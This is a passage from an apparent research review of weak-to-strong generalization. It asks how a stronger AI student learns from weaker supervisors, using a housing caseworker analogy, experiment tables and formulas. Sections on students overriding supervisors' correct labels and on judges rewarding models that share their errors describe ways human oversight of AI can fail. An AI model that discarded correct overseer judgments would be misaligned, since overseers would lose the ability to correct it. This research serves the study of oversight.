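where α is the supervisor's error rate in that group. The student corrects its supervisor if the right-hand side is below α. Disagreement counts against the student here, whereas in the misfit theorem it counts in the student's favour. The misfit theorem can give that credit because it assumes that the student is able to represent the truth.

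Lang and colleagues tested their account on film reviews. The supervisor was a crude rule that called a review negative if "horrible" appeared more often than "incredible", and positive if "incredible" appeared more often. The student was a simple classifier that used a pretrained model's representation of each review.

| Reviews that the rule labelled | Measured expansion | Rule's error | Student's error, worst of five runs |
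|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews and none, on balance, of those on positive ones.

If neither word was more frequent, the rule gave no label. A separate theorem covers unlabelled items, and it also assumes that they have labelled neighbours. On the unlabelled reviews, the student's worst error rates were 16% for negative and 29% for positive, well below the 50% that guessing would give.

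Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, build on this work but look for the signal inside each item. Some items contain an easy pattern that both the supervisor and the student can use, some a hard pattern that only the student can use, and some both. The supervisor correctly labels the items that contain both patterns because it recognises the easy one. The student can learn the hard pattern from those labels and then apply it to items without the easy one.

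At the housing office, an applicant might be so poor that anyone would call the claim eligible, and an obscure clause in the regulations might also make it eligible. The caseworker can then label the claim correctly without having read the clause. From enough claims like this, the student can learn how the clause works and apply it to claims where the applicant's poverty is less obvious.

Shin and colleagues tested this in a simulation where they hid the hard pattern from the supervisor. As they added items containing both the easy and hard patterns, the student improved most on items with only the hard pattern, where the supervisor was guessing. When few items contained both patterns, the student did worse than its supervisor even on the easy items, because it had learned from bad labels on the others. They also had a small Qwen model supervise a Llama model about sixteen times its size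 on 19 datasets. The student's accuracy generally rose with the estimated share of items containing both patterns.

If the caseworker knew nothing about the regulations and guessed on every such claim, her error rate there would be 50%, which is too high for Lang and colleagues' theorem. It requires a rate below 50% in each group it covers. Even at her actual 45%, the guarantee weakens quickly if the student does not always treat neighbours alike. The full bound then has another term, the share of items with unstable answers multiplied by 2α/(1 − 2α). That factor is 9 when α is 45%, so instability on 1% of claims adds nine percentage points to the limit on the student's error.

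One could put the regulations claims into a larger group on which she is more accurate on average. Correction would then depend on whether the claims she gets wrong have neighbours among those she gets right. A rule about savings that also decides many income claims might provide such neighbours, but a rule that applies to nothing else would not. By this reasoning, she may do better to leave blank the claims she can't judge, since the student can sometimes fill in blanks from labelled neighbours, and guesses would only give it wrong labels to learn from.

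On Shin and colleagues' account, the student learns nothing about the regulations from her guesses, however many she makes. How much it learns about the regulations depends on how many claims have both patterns. If none do, it cannot learn the regulations from her labels, and her guesses may make it worse at other claims.

Shin and colleagues find the useful items by first setting aside those on which the supervisor has low confidence. This could work for a small model that is unsure when it is guessing. It would fail for a caseworker who confidently applies last year's savings limit, because she would be as confident in her wrong labels as in her correct ones.

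Their model also assumes that the student can use every pattern the supervisor can. It therefore covers a student whose lead over the supervisor varies by area, however large that lead is, but not one that is behind the supervisor on home circumstances.

### Several supervisors

Li and Cai prove that the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one to rely on. This matters for human oversight teams, whose members would probably have different strengths. In the plane example, the truth is at (2,0) and the student is confined to the horizontal axis. A supervisor at (1,0) has a squared error of 1, and its student ends up with the same error. A supervisor at (2,3) has a squared error of 9, but its student lands on (2,0) and makes no error, because the supervisor's error is entirely vertical and the student can't move vertically.

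Similarly, when several supervisors' labels are combined, the weights that make the combined labels most accurate can be far from the weights that produce the best student. In simulations, the correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student was 0.70 when their errors were spread evenly over all directions, but only 0.34 when the errors had more structure. Li and Cai constructed these simulated supervisors and leave open whether real ones behave the same way. Still, a person who is excellent at some things and poor at others is more likely to resemble the structured case.

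No amount of unlabelled data can show which supervisor will teach best. The supervisor at (1,1) gives the same labels and produces the same student whether the truth is (2,0) or (2,1). Comparing supervisors with one another helps only partly, because it doesn't reveal a mistake they all share, like the one in the caseworkers' faulty manual.

A modest number of correct labels can be enough to choose good weights for the supervisors. With m supervisors, the best weights depend on at most m − 1 unknown quantities, so the expected loss from choosing imperfect weights falls roughly as (m − 1)/n with n correct labels and does not grow with the complexity of the student. But a random sample of correct labels can miss a rare kind of item. If 1% of claims involve some unusual living arrangement, a random audit of 100 claims has about a 37% chance of missing them all.

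These results apply to squared error and to students that learn linearly from labels, such as a network in which only the last layer is trained. If the student cannot represent part of the truth, no weighting of supervisors will let it learn that part, and the housing office would still need routing.

The office might want to use the student's own confidence to send claims to the right party. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses how learning from a weak supervisor affects the student's calibration. Even perfect calibration would not be enough, because confidence that is right on average can hide large differences between groups of claims, as in Peng and colleagues' example.

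## Experiments that change where the supervisor's errors fall

In theory, a student can correct mistakes scattered among correct labels more easily than mistakes that fill a whole group of items. Burns and colleagues tested this in 2023 by keeping the number of mistakes fixed and changing where they fell. The tests were small and preliminary, but they are directly relevant to a supervisor who judges some kinds of items reliably but cannot judge another. Later experiments have mostly tried to leave out the doubtful labels and train on the rest.

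### Six sets of labels with the same accuracy

For each text dataset, Burns and colleagues made six sets of labels, all exactly as accurate as a particular small model. One set was the small model's own labels. For each of the others, they started with the correct answers and flipped just enough of them to match the small model's error rate. They flipped the labels on:

- random items
- the items with the longest prompts
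- the items with the shortest prompts
- the items on which the strong ceiling model was least confident
- the items on which the ceiling model was most confidently correct

PGR varied widely between these sets, and so did the course of training. With the small model's labels, the student often improved at first and then began to learn their errors. With flips on the longest prompts, it learned the errors much sooner. With random flips, it often kept improving throughout training because it learned the correct pattern without the errors.

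Suppose a dataset has 1,000 items, the small model is 70% accurate and the strong ceiling is 90%. Each set then has 300 wrong labels. If those labels fall on the 300 longest items, a student could learn to give the opposite of its own best answer whenever the prompt is long. It would be right on 10% of the long items and 90% of the others, or 66% overall, for a PGR of −0.2. If the wrong labels are random flips, there is no such rule to learn, so the student could get close to 90%.

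Of the six sets, the one with flips on the longest prompts is most like a person who is blind in one region, because the student can tell from the input where the errors will be. But a person who knew nothing about long items would guess, and about half of her guesses would be right. She could guess on 600 items, be right on the other 400, and still average 70%. This set is harsher because its labels are wrong on every long item, which makes them more like those of a person with a firm misconception, such as the caseworker who applies last year's savings limit to every couple.

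Flipping the labels on the ceiling model's most confident correct answers creates a different kind of jagged profile. In the example, the ceiling model gets 100 items wrong, and all 300 flipped labels are on items it gets right, so the labels are correct on every item it misses. A student that always kept its own answers would reach 90% accuracy but learn nothing from those 100 correct labels, while one that followed the labels would be misled on the items where it was most reliable.

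Burns and colleagues point out that error patterns that generalize well are trivial to find, since randomly flipped labels do, but that such patterns are very unlike the human errors we want to study. Most weak-to-strong results depend on the small model's own errors, which are only one pattern among many.

### Errors the student can reproduce

A simpler experiment isolates why some errors are easier to correct. Burns and colleagues recorded a language model's internal activations on each question in a science dataset, as a long list of numbers. They then trained linear probes, which are classifiers that compute a weighted sum of these numbers. The supervisor was a probe that could use only the first part of the list. The student could use the whole list, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly by giving the remaining numbers zero weight.

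Burns and colleagues trained supervisors on 10,000 questions and had them label another 13,000. Students trained on these labels were barely more accurate than their supervisors, and they agreed with the labels much more often than the labels were correct, which means they had copied many of the errors. When Burns and colleagues instead used labels that were equally accurate but had random errors, the students were substantially more accurate than their labels.

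Another experiment combined the two kinds of error by taking labels from a probe that used 300 of the numbers and randomly flipping some of them. The student recovered roughly the probe's accuracy before the flips, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. People probably make both kinds, so a student may correct an overseer's lapses of attention but still learn the overseer's misconceptions.

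A short calculation shows why. Suppose the student can't distinguish the items in some group, and a fraction e of their labels are wrong. If it gives the correct answer a probability of q, its average training penalty is

penalty = −(1 − e) log q − e log(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest when q, the probability the student gives to the correct answer, equals 1 − e, where e is the supervisor's error rate. If 30% of labels are wrong at random, the student does best by giving the correct answer a probability of 70% everywhere, so its most likely answer is always correct. If the same errors fill a group the student can recognise, e is 1 inside the group and 0 outside it, so the student does best by being wrong on the whole group. It can learn these errors as one rule, whereas it would have to memorise random errors one at a time.

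A person who guesses is an intermediate case. In her blind region e is 0.5, so her labels favour neither answer on average. A student that already favours the correct answer may keep doing so if training is short, but fitting the labels closely would move its probability for each answer to 0.5.

Burns and colleagues also made imitation as easy as possible by adding a sentence stating the supervisor's verdict to each prompt. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although the method still helped on several tasks.

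In the main experiments, supervisors' errors were surprisingly hard to imitate. Larger students copied fewer of them than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to learn them. Human errors that fall within a recognisable subject may well be easier to copy, and copying already reduced performance considerably on text tasks. Stopping training at the best moment, before the student had absorbed too many errors, raised PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, but finding that moment required correct labels.

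### The confidence loss

The confidence loss is meant to stop the student from copying its supervisor's errors. For yes-or-no questions, Burns and colleagues define it as

loss = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, s)

Here f is the probability the student gives to "yes", w is the probability given by the supervisor's label, and s is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as f moves away from the target. The first term therefore rewards the student for agreeing with the supervisor, the second rewards it for becoming more confident in its own answer, and α sets the balance between them.

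The rounding threshold is set so that exactly half the items in each batch count as "yes", which suits datasets where half the correct answers are "yes". An answer just above the threshold counts as much as one the student is almost certain about. For unbalanced data, Burns and colleagues would estimate the proportion from the supervisor's predictions. This could bring back a systematic error. If the caseworker rejects too many couples, the proportion of eligible claims estimated from her labels will also be too low.

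The weight α starts at 0 and rises steadily over the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The two terms are equivalent to a single target, (1 − α)w + αs. With α at 0.75, the target works out as follows for two eligible claims at the housing office:

| Claim | Caseworker's label | Student's rounded answer | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulations, caseworker wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
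| Home circumstances, student wrong | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

When the student and the label disagree, the loss protects the student's answer, both on the regulations claim, where the student is right, and on the home-circumstances claim, where the label is right. Once α is above 0.5, which happens after about 13% of training for the largest students, no label can outweigh the student's own answer on the same item, however reliable the supervisor is in that region. Before then, the caseworker's labels could still change the student's answer, and labels on similar claims could help. After that, the loss works against further correction. If the student's answer won every disagreement, the office's accuracy would fall back to 87.5%, losing the six points that routing added.

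Favouring the student over a small-model supervisor carries little risk. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the text tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly by making the student copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. It sometimes made results worse when the two models were close in size. EleutherAI's *weak to strong*, which used a small Qwen model to supervise a Llama model on 21 open datasets, found that most modifications to the basic method did not help. Only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

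Burns and colleagues also tried an alternative that would handle the caseworker's labels better. It multiplies the supervisor's and student's probabilities for each answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This is the same as multiplying their odds, the rule for combining independent opinions. If the caseworker assigns 95% to the correct answer on a home-circumstances claim and the student assigns it 20%, the combined odds are 19 × 1/4 = 4.75. The target for the correct answer is then 83%, so it now matches her label. If she assigns 55% to the wrong answer on a regulations claim and the student assigns 95% to the correct one, the target for the correct answer is 94%, which matches the student's answer.

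This version beat ordinary training on the two text tasks tested, but did much worse than the main confidence loss. That ranking comes from supervisors with few strengths to preserve, so it may not hold for people. The product also depends on honest probabilities. A plain yes or no from the caseworker amounts to infinite odds and would overrule the student every time, including on the regulations.

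### Keeping the labels most likely to be right

Burns and colleagues tried removing bad labels instead of changing how the student learns from them. They kept only the 5% to 20% of labels in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, but stopped helping when accuracy reached roughly 70% to 80%. They saw the same pattern on text tasks and chess puzzles, even though the small models' confidence was usually well calibrated.

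They do not give a full explanation, but filtering has an obvious drawback: it discards at least 80% of the labels, and those that remain are mostly on items the supervisor found easy. This may be worthwhile when many labels are wrong, but when most are right, the student loses more useful examples than bad ones.

An overall accuracy of 70% is a poor guide to whether filtering will help when the supervisor is uneven. The caseworker's average of 78.5% is in the range where filtering stopped helping, but her 55% on regulations is in the range where it might help. If her confidence matched her accuracy, the most confident fifth of her labels would all be about home circumstances, and the student would get no labels on regulations or income papers. Taking the most confident labels within each region would preserve coverage, but her confidence probably would not separate good labels from bad ones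 on regulations.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues built a better filter by training a network to recognise correct labels, but it too favoured easier items. They think its benefits go beyond removing errors, partly because the selected labels push the student in more consistent directions during training. They also used each trained student as the supervisor of the next, and the gains accumulated. They leave noisy human labels for future work.

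*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) instead filters by the estimated probability that the student knows the answer to each question. If the probability is above a threshold, the method trains the student on its own answer. Otherwise, it uses the supervisor's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. The method improved results with supervisors that scored 65% to 67% and students whose ceilings were around 90% or higher.

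This is close to routing, and it could suit a jagged profile. If the student could detect that it can't judge home circumstances from a short file, it would rely on the caseworker where she is best. But the method smooths the supervisor's remaining labels because it treats them as unreliable. Two claims may look almost identical on file and differ only in something the caseworker learned at an interview. Smoothing would pull her two different, correct labels together and could remove the information that only she had. Smoothing would work better on her scattered errors about income papers.

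### Training only on easy items

Filtering the training data to keep mostly easy items relies on the student generalizing from them to harder ones, as does asking people to label only what they can judge. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization and usually test it with correct labels, so that only the difficulty of the training items varies.

On the chess website Lichess, a puzzle gets a high difficulty rating if strong players fail to solve it. Burns and colleagues tuned models on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated 2000 and above, they did about as well as the same models without tuning, or slightly worse.

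Even perfect labels on easy puzzles did not help with the hard ones. Part of the reason may be that human difficulty ratings are an imperfect guide to which puzzles are hard for models. The ratings also measure the difficulty of the whole solution, whereas the models had to find only the first move. Before fine-tuning, the models had already been trained on games between fairly strong players, so training on beginners' puzzles may have shifted them towards simpler problems.

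For text tasks, Burns and colleagues defined an item's difficulty as the size of the smallest model that answered it correctly, provided that all larger models did too. Even with no wrong labels, training on easier items generally gave worse results than training on harder ones. But large students often did well after training only on easy items, and smaller students' accuracy fell once the items were too hard for them.

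The researchers got stronger results when they trained on the 30% or 50% of questions that GPT-4 had ranked easiest. They warn that a noisy ranking could produce the same result, because some hard questions would end up in the easy set.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, were more optimistic. They used six human measures of difficulty, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps, and one measure based on how well smaller models predicted the answer. To compare easy with hard training data, they calculated the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

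SGR = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

The three terms are the model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy data, with no training, and after training on hard data. SGR therefore uses the student's own untrained accuracy as its baseline, while PGR uses the supervisor's accuracy. If a model scores 50% untrained, 57% after training on easy data, and 60% after training on hard data, its SGR is 70%.

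Across the six human measures, SGR was between 70% and 100% when they put up to ten examples in the prompt of Llama-2-70b, an open language model. Some of these estimates are very uncertain:

| Hard questions | Measure of difficulty | SGR | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school science | School grade | 96% | ±10 points |
| College science and mathematics | High school or college | 97% | ±59 points |
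| General-knowledge trivia | Reasoning steps | 72% | ±93 points |
| Mathematics word problems | Reasoning steps | 79% | ±60 points |

The result for grade-school science is solid, but the trivia result is consistent with easy data being useless. The labels also had less to add than the percentages might suggest, since the model scored 86% on the full set of grade-school questions with no examples and 92% with ten. Hase and colleagues believe the examples elicited knowledge the model already had, and they don't claim to have taught it new skills.

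Transfer weakened as the difference in difficulty between training and test questions grew. On college questions, SGR was 74% after training on eighth-grade questions and a still substantial 57% after training on third-grade ones.

They also examined when labelling errors on hard questions make it better to train on easy ones. Assuming that hard labels were wrong twice as often as easy ones, they found that easy data was better once the error rates reached 10% for easy data and 20% for hard data. The caseworker's error rates differ much more, at 5% on home circumstances and 45% on regulations. The comparison is limited, though, because claims about home circumstances are not an easier version of claims about regulations. Dropping her regulations labels would avoid her errors there, but the student would get no practice with the rules.

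### Easy for people, hard for models

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a much less hopeful conclusion by measuring difficulty for models. They collected the answers of thousands of language models to questions in six datasets and fitted a formula from educational testing:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when θ = β. Each dataset was sorted into ten groups by β, and a model was trained on one group at a time and tested on the other nine.

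Training helped most on groups of questions close in difficulty to the training set. The benefit shrank as the difference grew, and accuracy eventually fell below that of the untrained model. On a broad test of academic knowledge, a model trained on the easiest tenth of the questions did well on nearby groups, but its accuracy fell quickly from about the middle of the difficulty range. Results were broadly similar across seven models, although Qwen models transferred better than Llama models on mathematics word problems. The researchers conclude that earlier work, including that of Hase and colleagues, may have overestimated easy-to-hard generalization.

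Besides measuring difficulty differently, the two studies used different models and training. Hase and colleagues mostly used models that had not been tuned to follow instructions, so a few examples could reveal a lot of unused knowledge. Kordi and colleagues used instruction-tuned models, which probably had less unused knowledge to reveal, and updated all their parameters over five passes through a small group of questions. On grade-school science, training on any group barely changed performance on the others, so this result is weak evidence about easy labels in particular.

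The training method also affects how well models generalize to harder problems. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small planning problems and tested them on larger, harder ones. Every method improved results on the harder problems except plain supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own correct attempts, transferred best. Kordi and colleagues used only plain supervised fine-tuning.

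Easy data isn't necessarily the best choice for reinforcement learning, however. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained on the two hardest of five difficulty levels did best on a test with equal numbers of questions from all five. The case for training on easy items therefore depends on labels for hard items being wrong or too expensive to get, as they may be when people oversee a more capable system.

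The most useful finding from Kordi and colleagues for human oversight may be that human and model measures of difficulty agree so little. Questions at each school grade were spread fairly evenly across the ten levels of model difficulty. The strongest correlation between model difficulty and any human measure was 0.56, for answer length on competition mathematics problems. On the academic-knowledge test, questions with longer answers were slightly easier for models, with a correlation of −0.28.

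This could favour human supervisors. The labels a small model gets right probably cluster at the easy end of the model scale, so a student has to generalize to much harder questions. If people find different questions easy, their correct labels could cover the whole model scale, including questions that are hard for the student. Results from small-model supervisors would then underestimate how well easy-to-hard training works with people. But school grade and answer length are crude proxies for which questions people get right. Hase and colleagues found that the human measures correlated only weakly even with one another.

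Labels that span a wide range of difficulty also don't necessarily cover every kind of problem. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* kept the procedure the same but changed how the problem was represented. Training on one representation gave almost no benefit on another and sometimes did harm, though a two-stage curriculum reduced this problem. If changing only the representation can prevent transfer, a person's correct labels in one subject may do little for a subject she can't judge, even if they cover a wide range of difficulty.

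Models may nevertheless encode how difficult people find a problem. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes on the activations of 60 models on mathematics and coding problems. On problems from a mathematics competition, the probes' estimates correlated with human difficulty ratings at about 0.88. Estimates of difficulty for models were much less accurate. During reinforcement learning on one small mathematics model, the signal for human difficulty strengthened and the signal for model difficulty weakened.

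A signal like this could help to decide which labels to trust, because human labels are more likely to be wrong on problems that people find hard. It could also make those errors easier for the student to learn. If the student's activations already separate these problems from the rest, it can use that separation to identify where the labels are unreliable, much as prompt length made this possible in the 2023 experiments.

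## Experiments with supervisors that know things the student does not

A supervisor's wrong labels can harm a student, but its correct labels can contain knowledge the student lacks. For oversight, it matters whether the student learns anything from those correct labels or discards them along with the wrong ones.

### Measuring how far two models' errors overlap

In the housing example, one could check for shared errors by comparing how often the caseworker and the student were both right or both wrong with how often chance would make them match. Researchers who wanted to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people turned this comparison into a score, called error consistency. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy will both be right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. The measure is

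error consistency = (observed match − chance match) / (1 − chance match)

If the two 90% models actually match on 91% of items, error consistency is 9/18, or 0.5. A score of 0 means the errors overlap as much as those of unrelated models, and a negative score means they overlap less.

Goel and colleagues made two changes. They count two different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question as a disagreement, and they use the probability a model gives to each answer. A model that is 51% sure of "yes" then counts as very similar to one that is 51% sure of "no", and quite different from one that is 99% sure of "yes". Their training experiments used only yes-or-no questions, where the first change has no effect and the second made little difference.

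In the housing example, error consistency with the student is −0.07 for the caseworker and 0.03 for the small model. The signs are as expected, but the scores are close, even though the caseworker scores 15 points higher than the student on home circumstances and the small model scores lower than the student in every area. A single overlap score is therefore a poor guide to whether a supervisor's strengths lie in an area that someone could recognise.

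### How much the small supervisors had to offer

Goel and colleagues used four supervisors with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students with 7 to 9 billion, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Phi families. They trained every student with every supervisor on 15 of the text tasks from the 2023 experiments, which makes 180 training runs. All the runs used the confidence loss. The average accuracies were:

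| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Strong ceiling | 86.3% |
| Items that the supervisor or the ceiling model got right | 89.2% |

PGR calculated from these averages is 3.3/7.1, or 0.46. With the higher ceiling in the last row, it is 3.3/10, or 0.33. The two ceilings differ by the 2.9% of items that only the supervisor got right, which Goel and colleagues call its complementary knowledge. This is small compared with the 10% of items that only the ceiling model got right.

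The "weak" supervisor was also more accurate than the student at the start, because it had trained on correct labels for the task, while the student had only a newly trained classifier on top of a general-purpose model. Unlike the caseworker's advantage in knowing about home circumstances, this advantage disappeared once the student had correct labels too.

The supervisor's lead also depends partly on which experiments Goel and colleagues kept. They tried three more small supervisors but dropped them from the analysis. On some tasks, those supervisors were less accurate than the student was before training, and their labels made the student worse. These cases are especially relevant to overseers with serious weaknesses. Without them, the reported averages may be too favourable a guide to what happens when the supervisor starts out knowing less than the student.

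### Overlap and the size of the gain

The student gained more from training on tasks where its earlier errors had been less similar to the supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Similarity can be measured before training, unlike the misfit in Charikar and colleagues' theorem, so it could help someone choose a supervisor.

But part of this correlation is probably mechanical. A student that begins by guessing makes errors unrelated to anyone else's, so its similarity to the supervisor is close to zero, and it also has the most room to improve. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student, the correlation weakened to −0.35. It was still statistically significant, but it accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation in gains, compared with 72% for the raw correlation.

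Similarity also varied much more between tasks than between pairs of models on the same task, so the 180 runs are closer to 15 independent cases than to 180. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown a correlation, not a cause. Testing for a cause would require making a model less similar to another without making it less capable, and nobody has a good way to do that yet.

Overlap also matters when the supervisor marks answers instead of supplying them. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge other models' answers to hard questions without seeing the correct ones. A large Qwen judge accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a much larger Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave models whose errors were more similar to their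 own higher marks than those models' accuracy warranted. This makes sense, since a judge is unlikely to mark down a mistake it would make itself. By the same reasoning, an overseer with different blind spots could be a valuable checker even if she is less accurate overall.

### Did students learn what only the supervisor knew?

To find out where the gains came from, Goel and colleagues sorted items by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model had been right. They then measured how often the trained student was right in each group. In the table below, the shares follow from the average accuracies above:

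| Who was right | Share of new items | Student's accuracy on new items | Student's accuracy on training items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 76.3% | 97% | 98% |
| Only the ceiling model | 10.0% | 72% | 56% |
| Only the supervisor | 2.9% | 42% | 59% |
| Neither | 10.8% | 12% | 9% |

They focus on the 42.2%, the items that the ceiling model got wrong despite training on correct labels. They reason that if the student got these items right, it must have used knowledge from the supervisor.

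But that doesn't follow, because the same procedure could have produced many different ceiling models. One trained with another random seed or on other examples would make somewhat different mistakes, and would get some of these items right with no help from the supervisor. The student did train on other examples, since the ceiling model learned from one half of the training data and the student from the other.

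As a partial check, described in the paper's appendix, Goel and colleagues retrained models on correct labels from the other half of the data, and about 10% to 11% of the predictions changed. They compare this with the student's 12% accuracy on items that neither model got right, and conclude that 42% is well above what chance would explain.

I think this is the wrong comparison, because 11% is a rate for all items and the changes won't be spread evenly over them.

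If two ceiling models are equally accurate, half of the changed predictions, or 5.5% of all items, must go from wrong to right. The ceiling model is wrong on 13.7% of items, so a second one would correct about 40% (5.5/13.7) of the first one's errors.

This is a rough estimate. The 11% seems to cover supervisors as well as ceiling models, and large models may change fewer of their answers. If the rate for ceiling models were 7%, the same arithmetic would give 26%. But both figures are averages over all the ceiling model's errors, and a second ceiling model would probably do better on those that a small supervisor got right, which are presumably easier. Ordinary variation between training runs could therefore explain much, perhaps all, of the 42%. Goel and colleagues do not report a direct test, which would train a second ceiling model on correct labels for the student's half of the data and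 score it on the same four groups.

In their results for individual pairs of models, students got 41.3% of the supervisor-only items right when the supervisor came from their own model family and 42.5% when it came from another. The small difference is another reason to doubt that students were acquiring knowledge their own pretraining had missed, because supervisors from other families should have had more of it to pass on.

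The last column of the table is better evidence that the supervisor's labels changed what students believed. On training items, students were right more often where only the supervisor was right, and less often where only the ceiling model was. They had evidently learned some of the supervisor's individual answers, both right and wrong. On new items, their answers moved back towards the ceiling model's.

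This pattern would be disappointing for the housing office. The student might remember the caseworker's decisions about the applicants she labelled but still be poor at judging a new applicant's home circumstances.

### Weakening the labels for one skill

Goel and colleagues' supervisors had strengths scattered across individual items. *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities* (Zhou, Shen and Cheng, 2025) instead varied the supervisor's ability by skill. It used eight datasets, one for each skill: mathematics, reasoning about time, planning, fact-checking, common sense, logic, general facts and science. The models were from the Qwen-1.5 family, with 0.5, 1.8, 4 and 7 billion parameters. In the basic experiment, each model supervised the next size up.

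A student that learned all eight skills together did about as well on average as separate students that each learned one. Zhou and colleagues then made the supervision uneven by replacing the mathematics labels with labels from a smaller model and leaving the other seven sets alone. In a second test, they did the same to the labels for common sense and logic. The student's scores on the remaining skills barely changed. Leaving the chosen skills out of training also had little effect on the others.

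This is mildly reassuring about overseers with a known weak area, since bad labels for one skill did not undermine what the student learned from good labels for another. It also suggests that dropping labels for a subject the overseer can't judge need not hurt the student's performance in other subjects. But one of the seven comparisons is uninformative, because the student's planning score was close to zero anyway and weaker mathematics labels could hardly have lowered it.

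The skills were also easy to keep apart. Each had its own dataset and kind of question, so a student could learn different habits for each. Real work often mixes skills within a single item, and the experiment had no items like that. When the project manager rates the booking page for the veterinary clinic, one rating covers the client's wishes, the layout and the code. If she approves a page because it handles litters of puppies correctly, the approval also rewards whatever the code does with customers' addresses.

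More importantly, the supervisor in this experiment was weaker than the student at every skill. All the labels came from models smaller than the student, and replacing the mathematics labels widened the gap for that skill. The results therefore show that a student can tolerate worse labels for one skill, but not whether it would keep the benefit of labels that are better than its own answers.

### Correct labels that students overrode

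Zhou and colleagues also had each trained student answer its training questions again, and compared its answers with the supervisor's labels. Most answers matched. Where the two differed, the student was right more often than the supervisor, so it was more accurate overall. But students also got some questions wrong despite having been trained on the supervisor's correct labels for them.

They attribute this to overconfidence in the student. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because any student that corrects its supervisor will sometimes do so wrongly. When a label conflicts with what the student has learned from other items, the student has no direct way to tell whether the label is a mistake or an exception that the supervisor understands better. Showing overconfidence would require comparing the student's stated probabilities with how often it was right.

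Whatever the cause, overriding a small-model supervisor improves accuracy on balance, because the student is right more often than the supervisor when they disagree. The opposite is true of the caseworker's labels on home circumstances. She is right in 83% of disagreements there, so a student that overrode her in the same way would lose about five correct labels for every wrong one it corrected.

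A further experiment suggests that the supervisor's labels are useful in some way that their accuracy doesn't capture. Zhou and colleagues trained a second student on the first student's answers, which were more accurate on average than the supervisor's labels, but the second student did worse than the first. Training on a mixture of both sets of labels worked better than training on the first student's answers alone, but no better than training on the supervisor's labels.

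They say this is because the supervisor's labels are more diverse from the student's point of view. Complementary knowledge could be part of the reason, since the first student's answers no longer include the correct labels it overrode. But the kind of error may matter as much. The first student's mistakes are ones that a model of its type tends to make, so a second copy would learn them easily. A small model's mistakes are harder to imitate, as Burns and colleagues found. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

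### Selecting labels where supervisor and student disagree

To recover some of the lost labels, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate model to select them:

1. Train a student on all the supervisor's labels and have it answer the same questions again.
2. Train a classifier to accept answers on which the supervisor and the student agree, and to reject the student's answers where they disagree.
3. Apply the classifier to the supervisor's labels and keep the ones it accepts.
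4. Train the student on all the supervisor's labels first, and then on the selected ones.

The selected labels were more accurate than either the supervisor's full set or the student's answers. Among the disagreements, the classifier also kept a higher proportion of the cases in which only the supervisor was right. The students' average accuracy over the eight skills was:

| Supervisor and student (parameters) | Random selection | All labels | Selected labels |
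|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion | 52.5% | 56.1% | 59.2% |
| 1.8 billion and 4 billion | 63.5% | 68.0% | 69.1% |
| 4 billion and 7 billion | 74.3% | 76.1% | 77.1% |

The random selection contained as many labels as the classifier's, so its poor results show that the benefit came from which labels the classifier chose. The classifier's selection improved on using all the labels by three points for the smallest pair and about one point for the others.

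This method treats the student's answer as suspect whenever it disagrees with the supervisor's, which is the opposite bias from the confidence loss. That would suit the caseworker's labels on home circumstances. On regulations, however, the student is right in 94% of disagreements, so the classifier would learn to reject answers that are nearly all correct. Treating agreement as a sign of correctness is also risky if the supervisor and the student share errors. The method might work well for an uneven overseer if someone trained a separate classifier for each region and chose in advance whose answers to treat as suspect there. But that requires knowing her strengths, as routing does.

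### Several specialists in place of one generalist

No single person needs to be good at everything if each subject has its own overseer. Liu and Alahi (2024) tried this with image recognition in *Co-Supervised Learning*. Their supervisors used AlexNet, an image network from 2012, and their student used DINOv2, a much stronger and newer one. On ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 categories, they trained two supervisors for 500 categories each, then four for 250 each, then eight for 125 each.

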